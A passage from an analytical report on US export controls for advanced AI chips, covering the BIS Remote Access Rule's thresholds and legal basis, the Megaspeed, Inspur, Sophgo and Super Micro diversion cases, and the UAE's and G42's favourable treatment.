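These restrictions do not apply to data centers in the United States. Chips in Virginia have never been exported, so section 744.24 does not by its terms stop a Chinese company from renting ten thousand of them. One defense of this omission is that American authorities can inspect a building in Virginia and order its owner to hand over records. But the computing power would be just as useful to the Chinese company as computing power rented abroad, so anyone who thinks the danger lies in the computation will find the omission hard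 to justify.

### The older control and its 50 percent test

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret the 2023 headquarters test. The agency now reads "for an entity" to include cases where a covered company bought the chips through someone else, or was the data center's main remote user, with more than half of the center's total computing power. The second case depends on the customer's share of the data center, while section 744.24 depends on the absolute amount of computing power, so a customer can meet one test but not the other.

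| B300s in the data center | Rented to covered companies | Share | Over 12 million TPP? | Which control applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 to one company | 67% | No (10.8 million) | The 2023 control |
| 1,000 | 223 to one company | 22% | Yes (12.04 million) | Section 744.24 |
| 1,000 | 600 to one company | 60% | Yes (32.4 million) | Both |
| 1,000 | 200 to one company | 20% | No (10.8 million) | Neither |

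The 2023 control matters most for small providers with a single big client. Steptoe asks whether they can keep renting Chinese customers "bare-metal" servers, where one customer has the whole machine. The 50 percent test would hardly affect a large provider, since a Chinese company could rent 4,900 of a data center's 10,000 chips and stay under it. That rental would be more than twenty times the threshold in Section 744.24.

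### Where a head office helps

Most of the tests so far restrict companies' access because of where they are headquartered, but the Remote Access Rule also gives some companies easier access on that basis. American-owned buyers in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil are exempt from the license requirement that applies in those countries. BIS sees a high risk in all five that chips will end up with forbidden users. Monthly reports replace the license and cover the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. Separate terms cover the United Arab Emirates.

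The exemption has a practical justification, since BIS can fine an American parent and demand its records but has little power over a Singaporean owner with no business in the United States. But the exemption does not depend on a company's conduct. A Singapore cloud company that has never had a Chinese client must apply for each purchase, while an American competitor with several Chinese clients, all below the threshold, only has to file reports.

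When BIS reviews an application from one of the five countries, it also considers how effective that country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with American enforcement. Steptoe reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and has threatened them with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the US system. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

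The last headquarters test applies to chip designers. A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent advanced chips might design its own and have a foreign foundry make them. BIS already presumed that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless the foundry could show otherwise. The new rule gives foundries fewer ways to show this and now requires them to have a license to supply such chips to any destination if BIS regards the designer as neither "approved" nor "authorized".

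To be authorized, a designer must have its head office in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly close US allies. Israel is in neither group, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that don't already have approved status. An Israeli company whose chips are made in Taiwan for customers in Germany may therefore need a license at the foundry, even though no Chinese company is involved. BIS uses the location of a designer's head office to decide roughly how far to trust what the designer says about its own chip, and will wrongly distrust many honest companies as a result.

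### Does export law reach a rented chip?

WilmerHale questions whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, authorizes all of the new rule, because BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR.

Many in Congress had assumed that existing law did not cover remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told the House that physical export controls do not apply to it, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that the bill would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to controlled equipment where it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026.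 The Senate has not, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale add that BIS argued for the bill, which is awkward now that the agency claims it already had much of that power.

The strength of BIS's position depends on which transactions it is trying to control, and its position on new shipments is strong. Someone who sends a server from California to Johor is exporting it, and export law has long made licenses depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. BIS can say that its old advice was about the data center's service to its Chinese client, which involves no shipment, and not about the seller's shipment to the data center.

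BIS's case is weaker for chips already abroad. When an operator in Johor replaces a Malaysian client with a Chinese one, no chip moves. BIS can point out that the EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user there, and that this definition is much older than the dispute over cloud computing. Opponents can reply that BIS is in effect licensing a service, and that Congress was considering whether to give it that power.

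The 90-day deadline is harder still to fit into this scheme. A data center that keeps serving an existing client makes no export, transfer or change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the license would lift. Steptoe quotes the rule's warning that operators without a license may "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS is relying on its control over their future chip orders. That threat may be enough to secure compliance from a business that has to replace its chips every few years.

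The most contentious claim in the preamble is that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments in which the Chinese company itself receives or uses the chips. BIS advises companies that violated the control to report themselves. A company that built a data center mainly for a Chinese client in 2024, believing on its lawyers' advice that this was legal, may now have to decide whether to do so.

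BIS has a respectable argument based on the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 text. Buying servers in order to rent nearly all of them to one company could fairly be called buying them for that company. BIS can also argue that an agency may welcome a bill that removes doubt without conceding that it lacked the power. It can add that the bill would go further than the old control, which covers only a data center's main user. Courts seldom read much into a bill that Congress has not enacted.

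Even so, the claim fits poorly with how BIS behaved. BIS did not withdraw its cloud advice, and it supported a bill to close the gap. In May 2025 it told sellers to treat access to computing power as a warning sign, without mentioning a 50 percent limit. National Law Review mocks the new reading as retroactive. BIS could probably defend applying it to future shipments, now that everyone has notice of it, but a large penalty for a rental that began in 2024 would be much harder to defend.

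### A rule that BIS attributed to others

BIS announced the rule on 16 November and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, though the document was issued in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report, former Commerce official Christopher Padilla called the way BIS distanced itself from the rule unprecedented and thought that coordination between departments might have broken down.

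The quarrel between Treasury and Commerce was already public. Three days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained on television that Commerce was holding up restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese clients. Commerce "has the pen", he said (*Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026). Horsley (2026), in *New rule aims to close loophole on chip exports*, attributes the dispute partly to the departments' different jobs, since Commerce promotes American sales abroad and Treasury wanted a harder line on China. President Trump declined to take a side and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

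Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued that the rule was a response to the scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal probably explains the rule's date, but it explains the contents less well, because The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had reported in August that a small group in the administration was drafting such a rule, and the final text is 132 pages long.

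The split may affect how the rule works. BIS has to process the applications and decide which cases to pursue, and "case by case" gives it a lot of discretion. If its leaders think the rule is too harsh, they can grant licenses freely. If they fear another public rebuke, they can leave applications undecided until the 90 days run out. Applicants have no published standard for predicting which will happen.

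China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, immediately accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and of breaking understandings between the two countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. Washington was tightening this control on Chinese companies a week after the two governments had extended the truce that keeps another, the Affiliates Rule, suspended.

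### Selling H200s while restricting rentals

The United States had also been loosening its limits on direct sales. In December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 BIS adopted a case-by-case review of those sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) gives the technical limits as a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily with a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X barely qualifies at 20,919. The B200 and B300 are far too fast to qualify.

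BIS also asked applicants to show that the sales would not reduce the supply available to US customers, and it capped the volume of each product going to China at half the volume going to US customers.

A Chinese company that wants 758 H200s needs a license whether it installs them in Shanghai or rents them in Johor, and BIS promises a case-by-case review either way. Treating the two alike looks odd, because a rental is arguably safer. A data center can log what its customers do and cut them off, but nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai. If BIS approved a sale of 10,000 H200s to a company there, the company would own about 158 million TPP, 13 times the amount that triggers the rental rule.

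The policies are easier to reconcile for the newest chips. China can't buy the faster B300 under the January policy, and renting was the obvious way to use it, so blocking sales while allowing unlimited rental would have made little sense. That doesn't explain why section 744.24 also counts rented H200s.

Officials don't seem to agree on what the policy is. In his complaint about Megaspeed, Bessent said Trump had made it clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s". The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so whether it is "above" the H100 depends on the measure.

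Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said on its November 2026 earnings call it was no longer selling licensed H200s to China. It still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### The chip measures in the defense bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from BIS. According to Eastland, the responsible leaders in both chambers had agreed by 4 December 2026 to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package, and the White House could still ask for changes.

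The AI OVERWATCH Act concerns sales like those of the H200. Kasanmascheff reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed it by 42 votes to 2. As introduced in the House, the act would make the Commerce Department notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses for China. Congress could then block a license, but only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In most cases, then, the act would let Congress delay a sale and argue about it publicly, but Congress would have a real chance of stopping the sale only if opposition was overwhelming.

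The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be tracked so that officials could tell which country they were in. Tracking could help catch smugglers, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor, because those chips are in the country listed on their export papers. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China.

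None of the three measures would give BIS the explicit power over remote access that the House approved in January. If the defense bill passes with only these measures, data centers that challenge section 744.24 could still argue that Congress considered giving BIS that power but did not.

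## Subsidiaries and intermediaries: Megaspeed, Inspur and Sophgo

A seller who checks only whether a customer is on the Entity List will approve any company that BIS hasn't listed, no matter who controls it. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips themselves have obtained chips or computing power through companies that passed this check. Some of what they did was legal, since a company may sell or rename a subsidiary, and until November 2026 renting chips in a foreign data center looked lawful too. Sending those chips to China without a license was illegal. News reports often call all of this "smuggling", but prosecutors can only act against the illegal shipments, and the government would have to change the rules to stop the rest.

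### Megaspeed's change of owner

Megaspeed is the Singapore company that Treasury Secretary Bessent accused the Commerce Department of failing to restrict. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and was renamed Megaspeed in March 2023, according to company filings that Reuters examined for Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that 7Road was a Chinese gaming company with state investors. At the time of the renaming, Megaspeed belonged to Huang Le Limited, and Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, ran it.

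In November 2023, ownership of Megaspeed passed to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, the company became an official Nvidia cloud partner, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?*. Filings list the owner as Swiftdata, a Singapore company that was about a month old and had Tan as a director.

BIS had published the headquarters test that October, and it took effect on 17 November. Under its new owner, Megaspeed was a Singapore company with a Singapore parent, so it formally passed. Passing may have been the purpose of the sale, but the dates don't prove it. Whether Megaspeed would have failed the test under its old owner depends on where Huang Le Limited was headquartered.

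The filings also may not have shown who actually ran the company. They list only Tan and a company secretary as officers, and according to media reports, Alice Huang stepped down as managing director in November 2023. But when American investigators visited in June 2025, they interviewed her as chief executive. Megaspeed says she left that August.

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Trade records show that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought more than $4.8 billion of advanced processors and servers between June 2024 and February 2026. Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI company, which also helped finance Megaspeed. A Reuters report, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), describes a 2024 loan to Speedmatrix from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary.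 Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral.

None of the ownership or headquarters tests covers loans. But a lender with a claim on all of a company's assets may have more influence over it than a 10 percent shareholder, especially if the lender's parent is also a major customer.

### What nobody has proved about Megaspeed

Renting to Alibaba was probably lawful when Megaspeed did it, although BIS's new reading of the 2023 control could cause legal problems for any data center that Alibaba mainly used. The more serious allegation is that some of the chips were sent on to China. Singapore's authorities suspect that servers declared for export to Malaysia ended up elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). On 13 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs officials to find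 out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips and, if so, whether that was legal. Malaysia has required a permit for such re-exports since July 2025.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, the Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. The ministry now says that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared". This removes one of Megaspeed's defenses but doesn't show that any chips reached China. By late November 2026 the United States had announced no charges against the company.

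### Two years to a listing

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026.

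BIS did not need proof of smuggling to act sooner. It can add a company to the Entity List if specific facts give it "reasonable cause to believe" that the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. An agency might wait to avoid disrupting a criminal investigation, but the two departments did not give that reason in their joint statement on the case. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that they did not mention the Entity List.

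Relations with Beijing are a more likely explanation. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with China. BIS had listed nobody since October 2025. Then, on 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. China calls the accusation groundless. Bessent's public complaint followed, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed. The listing came less than four weeks after the Times report. Little publicly known about Megaspeed's business had changed in that time, so the scandal probably explains the timing.

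Nvidia's own ban doesn't seem to have stopped Megaspeed, which kept buying chips after June 2025, according to Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that McGuire also asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and an Indonesian subsidiary. If it didn't, the ban had the same weakness as the old Entity List, which didn't automatically cover subsidiaries.

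BIS listed seven companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex, and a Commerce official said all seven had links to Megaspeed. The suspended Affiliates Rule would probably have covered Speedmatrix as Megaspeed's subsidiary, but BIS would still have had to name Swiftdata, which owns Megaspeed, and Apex, which belongs to Alibaba. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that BIS gave the same reason for all seven, a significant risk that they would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted any and promised to pursue "all legal avenues". Even if Apex never has, that doesn't fully answer a finding about future risk. But the publicly reported case against Apex consists mostly of a loan and a business relationship, which is weak support for that finding.

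McGuire also questioned whether the listing would block AI chips at all, because BIS had left out "footnote 4". Many earlier listings of Chinese AI and chip companies include this note, which extends them to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. The omission could matter because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. BIS answered that American rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made. That looks right, since the foreign direct product rule for those chips applies worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* concludes that the omission matters mainly for slower foreign-made chips and networking equipment. Malaysia's response may hurt Megaspeed more, because the trade ministry said it would advise data centers not to provide space or services to the seven companies, and Speedmatrix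 is a tenant in other companies' buildings.

### Inspur and its American affiliate

Inspur is one of the world's largest makers of servers, and the Chinese province of Shandong owns most of it. BIS listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023, saying that it had sought American technology for military supercomputers. The listing did not cover one Inspur subsidiary, so Intel and others could keep selling to it, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*. BIS did not respond until March 2025, when it listed six subsidiaries, including Inspur Taiwan and Inspur Software, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

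Inspur's American subsidiary, which was renamed Aivres in 2023, was not among the six. It builds servers in California using Nvidia chips. From April 2024 to February 2026, it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers and equipment with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. The buyers, including Megaspeed and Aolani, were data centers and technology companies that serve Chinese groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance. Aolani planned to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

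It isn't clear who owns Aivres now. According to Asia Times, Inspur's Shenzhen-listed company still reported Aivres as wholly owned in August 2023, but its annual report the following April no longer mentioned Aivres. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Inspur held a stake of about a third. PC Gamer says the stake is in Aivres's parent, while Aivres is an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group, according to court filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. These accounts would be consistent if Inspur Group owned a third of IEIT and IEIT controlled Aivres.

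The Affiliates Rule does not cover American companies, even wholly owned ones. The size of the stake in Aivres therefore matters less than commentators suggest when they point out that one-third would be below the rule's 50 percent threshold. BIS may not be able to put Aivres on the Entity List either, because the statute behind the list, as BIS summarizes it in its 2025 listing of Sophgo, provides for a list of "foreign persons". This is at least part of the answer to critics who ask why BIS never listed Aivres.

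BIS can still control Aivres's exports. Aivres would need a license to ship advanced chips to Inspur in China, but it did not need one to ship them to a data center in Indonesia.

### A rental in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced one transaction in which Aivres sold 32 racks of Nvidia servers, containing roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat had already lined up a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care.

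PC Gamer wrote that the chips "made their way to China", and Asia Times also described Aivres servers as diverted there. But in Tom's Hardware's account of the same investigation, the servers are in Jakarta and the Shanghai company uses them remotely. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. If that account is right, the chips' owner rented them out rather than diverting them, although its customer could not have imported them.

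Under the Remote Access Rule, Aivres would now need a license to make the same sale if it knew about the customer. The B200 is rated at 36,000 TPP, so 32 racks of 72 chips come to about 83 million, nearly seven times the new threshold. Five racks, which would cost about $16 million at the price Indosat paid, would be enough to cross it. Speedmatrix bought about 300 times as much hardware as that, so Megaspeed could easily have exceeded the limit with a single large client.

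Another part of Inspur's reported network looks more like diversion. Inspur companies supplied technology to an electronics manufacturer in Malaysia, which shipped servers to a new Chinese company called Maginfra. In six months Maginfra imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia, including over 1,500 at prices typical of high-end AI machines. Customs records don't identify the chips inside, so they don't prove a violation.

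Maginfra belongs to the Chinese government and has no direct link to Inspur on paper. But its offices are down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and former Inspur employees are responsible for many of its patents. A control test might identify it as part of Inspur if an official had time to gather this evidence. BIS instead granted Maginfra a license for H200 chips in 2026. The decision may have been defensible on other grounds, but it shows how easily a new company can start with a clean record.

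### Sophgo and the foundries

The 2020 rule barred foundries that used American technology from supplying Huawei with chips without a license. In October 2024, news outlets reported that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC reportedly stopped supplying Sophgo, a Beijing chip designer that had ordered a chip matching the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

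Sophgo was openly Chinese, so a headquarters test would have identified it. But a foundry could still make chips for a Chinese designer if they were below the performance limits, so TSMC needed to know how powerful the finished product would be and who would use it. It relied largely on what the customer said about both.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained in its January foundry rule why its earlier red flags had not solved this problem. The existing red flag applied to chip designs that had both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's computing. Some chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes stopped foundries from studying a customer's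 design, and performance was hard to judge from a design file anyway.

BIS therefore began to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip. A foundry could overcome this presumption only with information from a source that BIS trusted. The rule listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony, and 24 approved packaging companies that could vouch for the number of transistors in the finished product. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could also qualify provisionally as "authorized" if they gave information about themselves to the foundry, which passed it on to BIS every quarter. The foundry had to complete a vetting form on each of these designers, and any unresolved concern counted as a red flag.

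No designer with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country could join the approved list. BIS reasoned that such companies might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A front company in Taiwan would pass this headquarters test. The vetting forms and quarterly reports are meant to catch such a company, but they depend partly on what it tells the foundry.

On the day the rule took effect, BIS also added Sophgo and 15 related entities to the Entity List. Fourteen of the 16 are in China and two are in Singapore. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) cites their work on advanced chips, their sales to Chinese public security bodies and a "risk of diversion to Huawei". It does not mention TSMC or say that Sophgo knowingly supplied Huawei. BIS applied footnote 4 to all 16.

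### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan made public a case about diverting servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a plan to sell the servers to a company in Southeast Asia and secretly send them on to China. The plan did not exploit ownership rules. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Fortune (2026) identifies it as Super Micro, the California server maker. The indictment does not charge Super Micro.

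The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Each faces three counts: conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, conspiring to smuggle goods from the United States, and conspiring to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five each. All three men are presumed innocent. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

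According to the indictment, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants allegedly used false documents to present the buyer as the real user, and set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

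If the allegations are true, the defendants broke rules that had been in force for years. A stricter ownership test would have made no difference unless the buyer had a hidden Chinese owner, which prosecutors do not allege. A new license requirement would not have helped much either, since a buyer who lies to auditors could also lie on an application. Inspectors would have had to confirm that the machines in the warehouse were the ones on the invoice.

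### Which test would have caught them

The table applies each test to the companies as they were when they obtained the chips or computing power. It shows which companies each test would have covered if BIS had applied it then, not what the law required.

| Channel | Name | 50% ownership | Headquarters | Control | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur's Chinese subsidiaries, 2023–25 | No | Yes, if Inspur Group held half | Yes | Yes | Probably |
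| Indosat, renting to INF Tech | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Megaspeed, renting to Alibaba | No | No | No, on paper | Possibly | Yes |
| Sophgo, ordering from TSMC | No | No known Huawei stake | Yes, but its chips could still be lawful | No known Huawei control | Yes, if traced to Huawei |
| The buyer in the Super Micro case | No | No tie alleged | No tie alleged | No tie alleged | Yes, if inspectors saw the real servers |

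The 50 percent test performs second worst, after the name check. It works against ordinary subsidiaries, which are common, and would have saved BIS some of the work of listing Inspur's companies one at a time. But it would have missed the channels that attracted the most attention, because the buyers were independent, had changed owners or had no known listed owner.

A control test would work better against a company like Megaspeed, whose registered owner may not have been in charge. But American officials were still investigating Megaspeed's ownership two years after opening their inquiry, and a chip seller could hardly have investigated it faster.

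Actual use is the only test that could have caught every case in the table, but it's also the hardest to apply. A seller can look up a customer's name or head office before shipping, but it learns what happens to the chips only later, from a customer who may be lying. The Remote Access Rule is meant to address this by making sellers collect information about use in advance. That should work reasonably well for companies like Indosat, which has a large lawful business to protect, but less well for a company that exists only to pass servers on to China and has no such reason to answer truthfully.

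## Cutting ties with China as the price of chips: G42 and the Gulf states

G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, gave up Chinese ties so that the US government would let it buy American chips openly. Megaspeed and Inspur kept theirs while American chips continued to reach them or their affiliates.

G42 runs data centers and sells computing power from Abu Dhabi, partly through its cloud division, Core42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. G42 previously had Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, and Semafor reports that earlier US administrations feared advanced chips could leak to China through the UAE. BIS could act on that fear because it required a license to send advanced AI chips to countries in Country Group D:4, where it had placed the UAE over concerns about missile technology.

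G42 got rid of the Huawei equipment and the ByteDance stake in 2024, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. In April of that year, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat. The Edge Singapore reports that G42's promise to drop Huawei had cleared the way for the deal.

The UAE also signed an assurance agreement with the US government. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, describes the result in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) as a "regulated technology environment". It has physical protections against removing the chips and controls on who can log in to them. Al Kaissi says the US government and Microsoft heavily influenced the design.

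A promise to cut ties with China is easier to check than most, because an inspector can see whether Huawei equipment is still in a building, and an American company with a board seat can ask who the customers are. But the separation doesn't extend to G42's owners. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that holds shares in G42, still invests in China.

### The chips arrive

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus there. In November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) presents the decision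 as a regulatory precedent, but other countries can't easily follow it without knowing what the requirements were.

In February 2026, G42 announced plans to develop a stronger assurance system. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the system would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly (quoted in Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The first Nvidia chips had arrived in the UAE by May.

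If the system works as Helberg described, American officials will know far more about G42's servers than they knew about Megaspeed's. Tracking the chips is easier than checking who uses them. If each GB300 counts as one B300, a Chinese company would pass the threshold in the Remote Access Rule by renting 223 of G42's 35,000 chips, or about 0.6 percent. The chips would not move, so only the checks on users could reveal the rental. When Helberg testified, G42 had announced only that it intended to introduce the system. Its value depends on whether American officials can inspect the usage records themselves or must accept the company's summary.

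### License-free until April 2027

BIS went much further on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of the missile group and into Country Group A:5, which includes close US allies. BIS kept the license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE but exempted these buyers:

- agencies of the UAE government, though not state-owned companies or contractors
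- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. The exemption doesn't override BIS's separate controls on how buyers use their chips, so if G42 rents too much computing power to Chinese companies, its suppliers should still need a license under the Remote Access Rule.

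The approvals for G42 and Core42 last 270 days, until 6 April 2027. BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list. The Secretary of Commerce would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The published criteria are US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record and its ability to comply.

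BIS did not define a "U.S. company". EnterpriseAM reports that export control specialists had never seen such language, did not know whether to take it seriously, and could not see how it fitted the national security reasoning that is supposed to guide these decisions. The article suggests several possible meanings, and June Park, a political economist whom it interviewed, suggests that the term could also involve moving a company's headquarters.

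| Possible meaning | What G42 would do | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Register in a US state | Owners, directors and staff |
| Headquarters | Move its head office to the United States | Owners and data centers |
| Ownership | Sell a majority to American investors | Sheikh Tahnoon's influence, if he kept special voting rights |
| Control of sensitive work | Put part of the business under a separate American-controlled board | Emirati control of the rest |

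Incorporation would be cheap, and BIS would learn almost nothing from it about who could use the chips. A majority sale would change more, but a minority owner can keep control of a company through its board, which is also a problem with the 50 percent test in the Affiliates Rule.

The phrase about US companies is in the preamble, which explains the regulation. Under the regulation itself, the approvals expire automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so on a literal reading G42 could become American and still lose its exemption. Being American doesn't exempt a buyer in the UAE, since US companies that aren't on the list also have to apply. G42's surest way to keep its exemption might be to sell a majority stake to one of the eight listed companies, because their approval extends to subsidiaries.

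G42 has at least considered selling a majority stake to American companies. Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September 2026, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in July that Emirati officials were indicating such a plan. No deal has followed. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring, which seems more likely as long as BIS can renew the approvals just by giving notice.

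The expiry date makes sense even if U.S. officials haven't decided what counts as a U.S. company. BIS can let the approvals lapse without proving misconduct, and the administration can ask for something in return for renewing them. EnterpriseAM also suggests that the administration may want a stake for itself, like the one it took in Intel. This is the most speculative of EnterpriseAM's explanations, because the published rule has no provision for a stake.

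### The UAE under the November rule

In July, BIS had written the exemption into the regulation only for the weaker class of controlled chips. Approved buyers of the most powerful chips had an awkward basis for spending billions of dollars because, as Mondaq points out, they had to rely on a statement in the preamble about which license requirements BIS would enforce.

The November rule replaced this arrangement with a new license requirement for the UAE. Holland & Knight reports an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, which appears to make the exemption more secure. BIS presumes that it will approve applications from other buyers in the UAE. Approval in the UAE still depends on a list of names, whereas American ownership can be enough in the five countries that BIS singled out for new license requirements.

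### What the UAE was rewarded for

In the July rule, BIS gives several reasons for the UAE's new status, few of which concern G42's links to China. It cites the country's help in "Operation Epic Fury", the US war against Iran, along with its trade with the United States and Emirati investments there, which BIS values at more than $1 trillion. It also praises the UAE's export controls and notes that a BIS officer stationed in the country works with local authorities against illegal procurement.

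The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Emirati officials asked the White House for better export status after the war began, and got a warmer reception than before. An American official said the fighting had shown that the UAE was a reliable ally.

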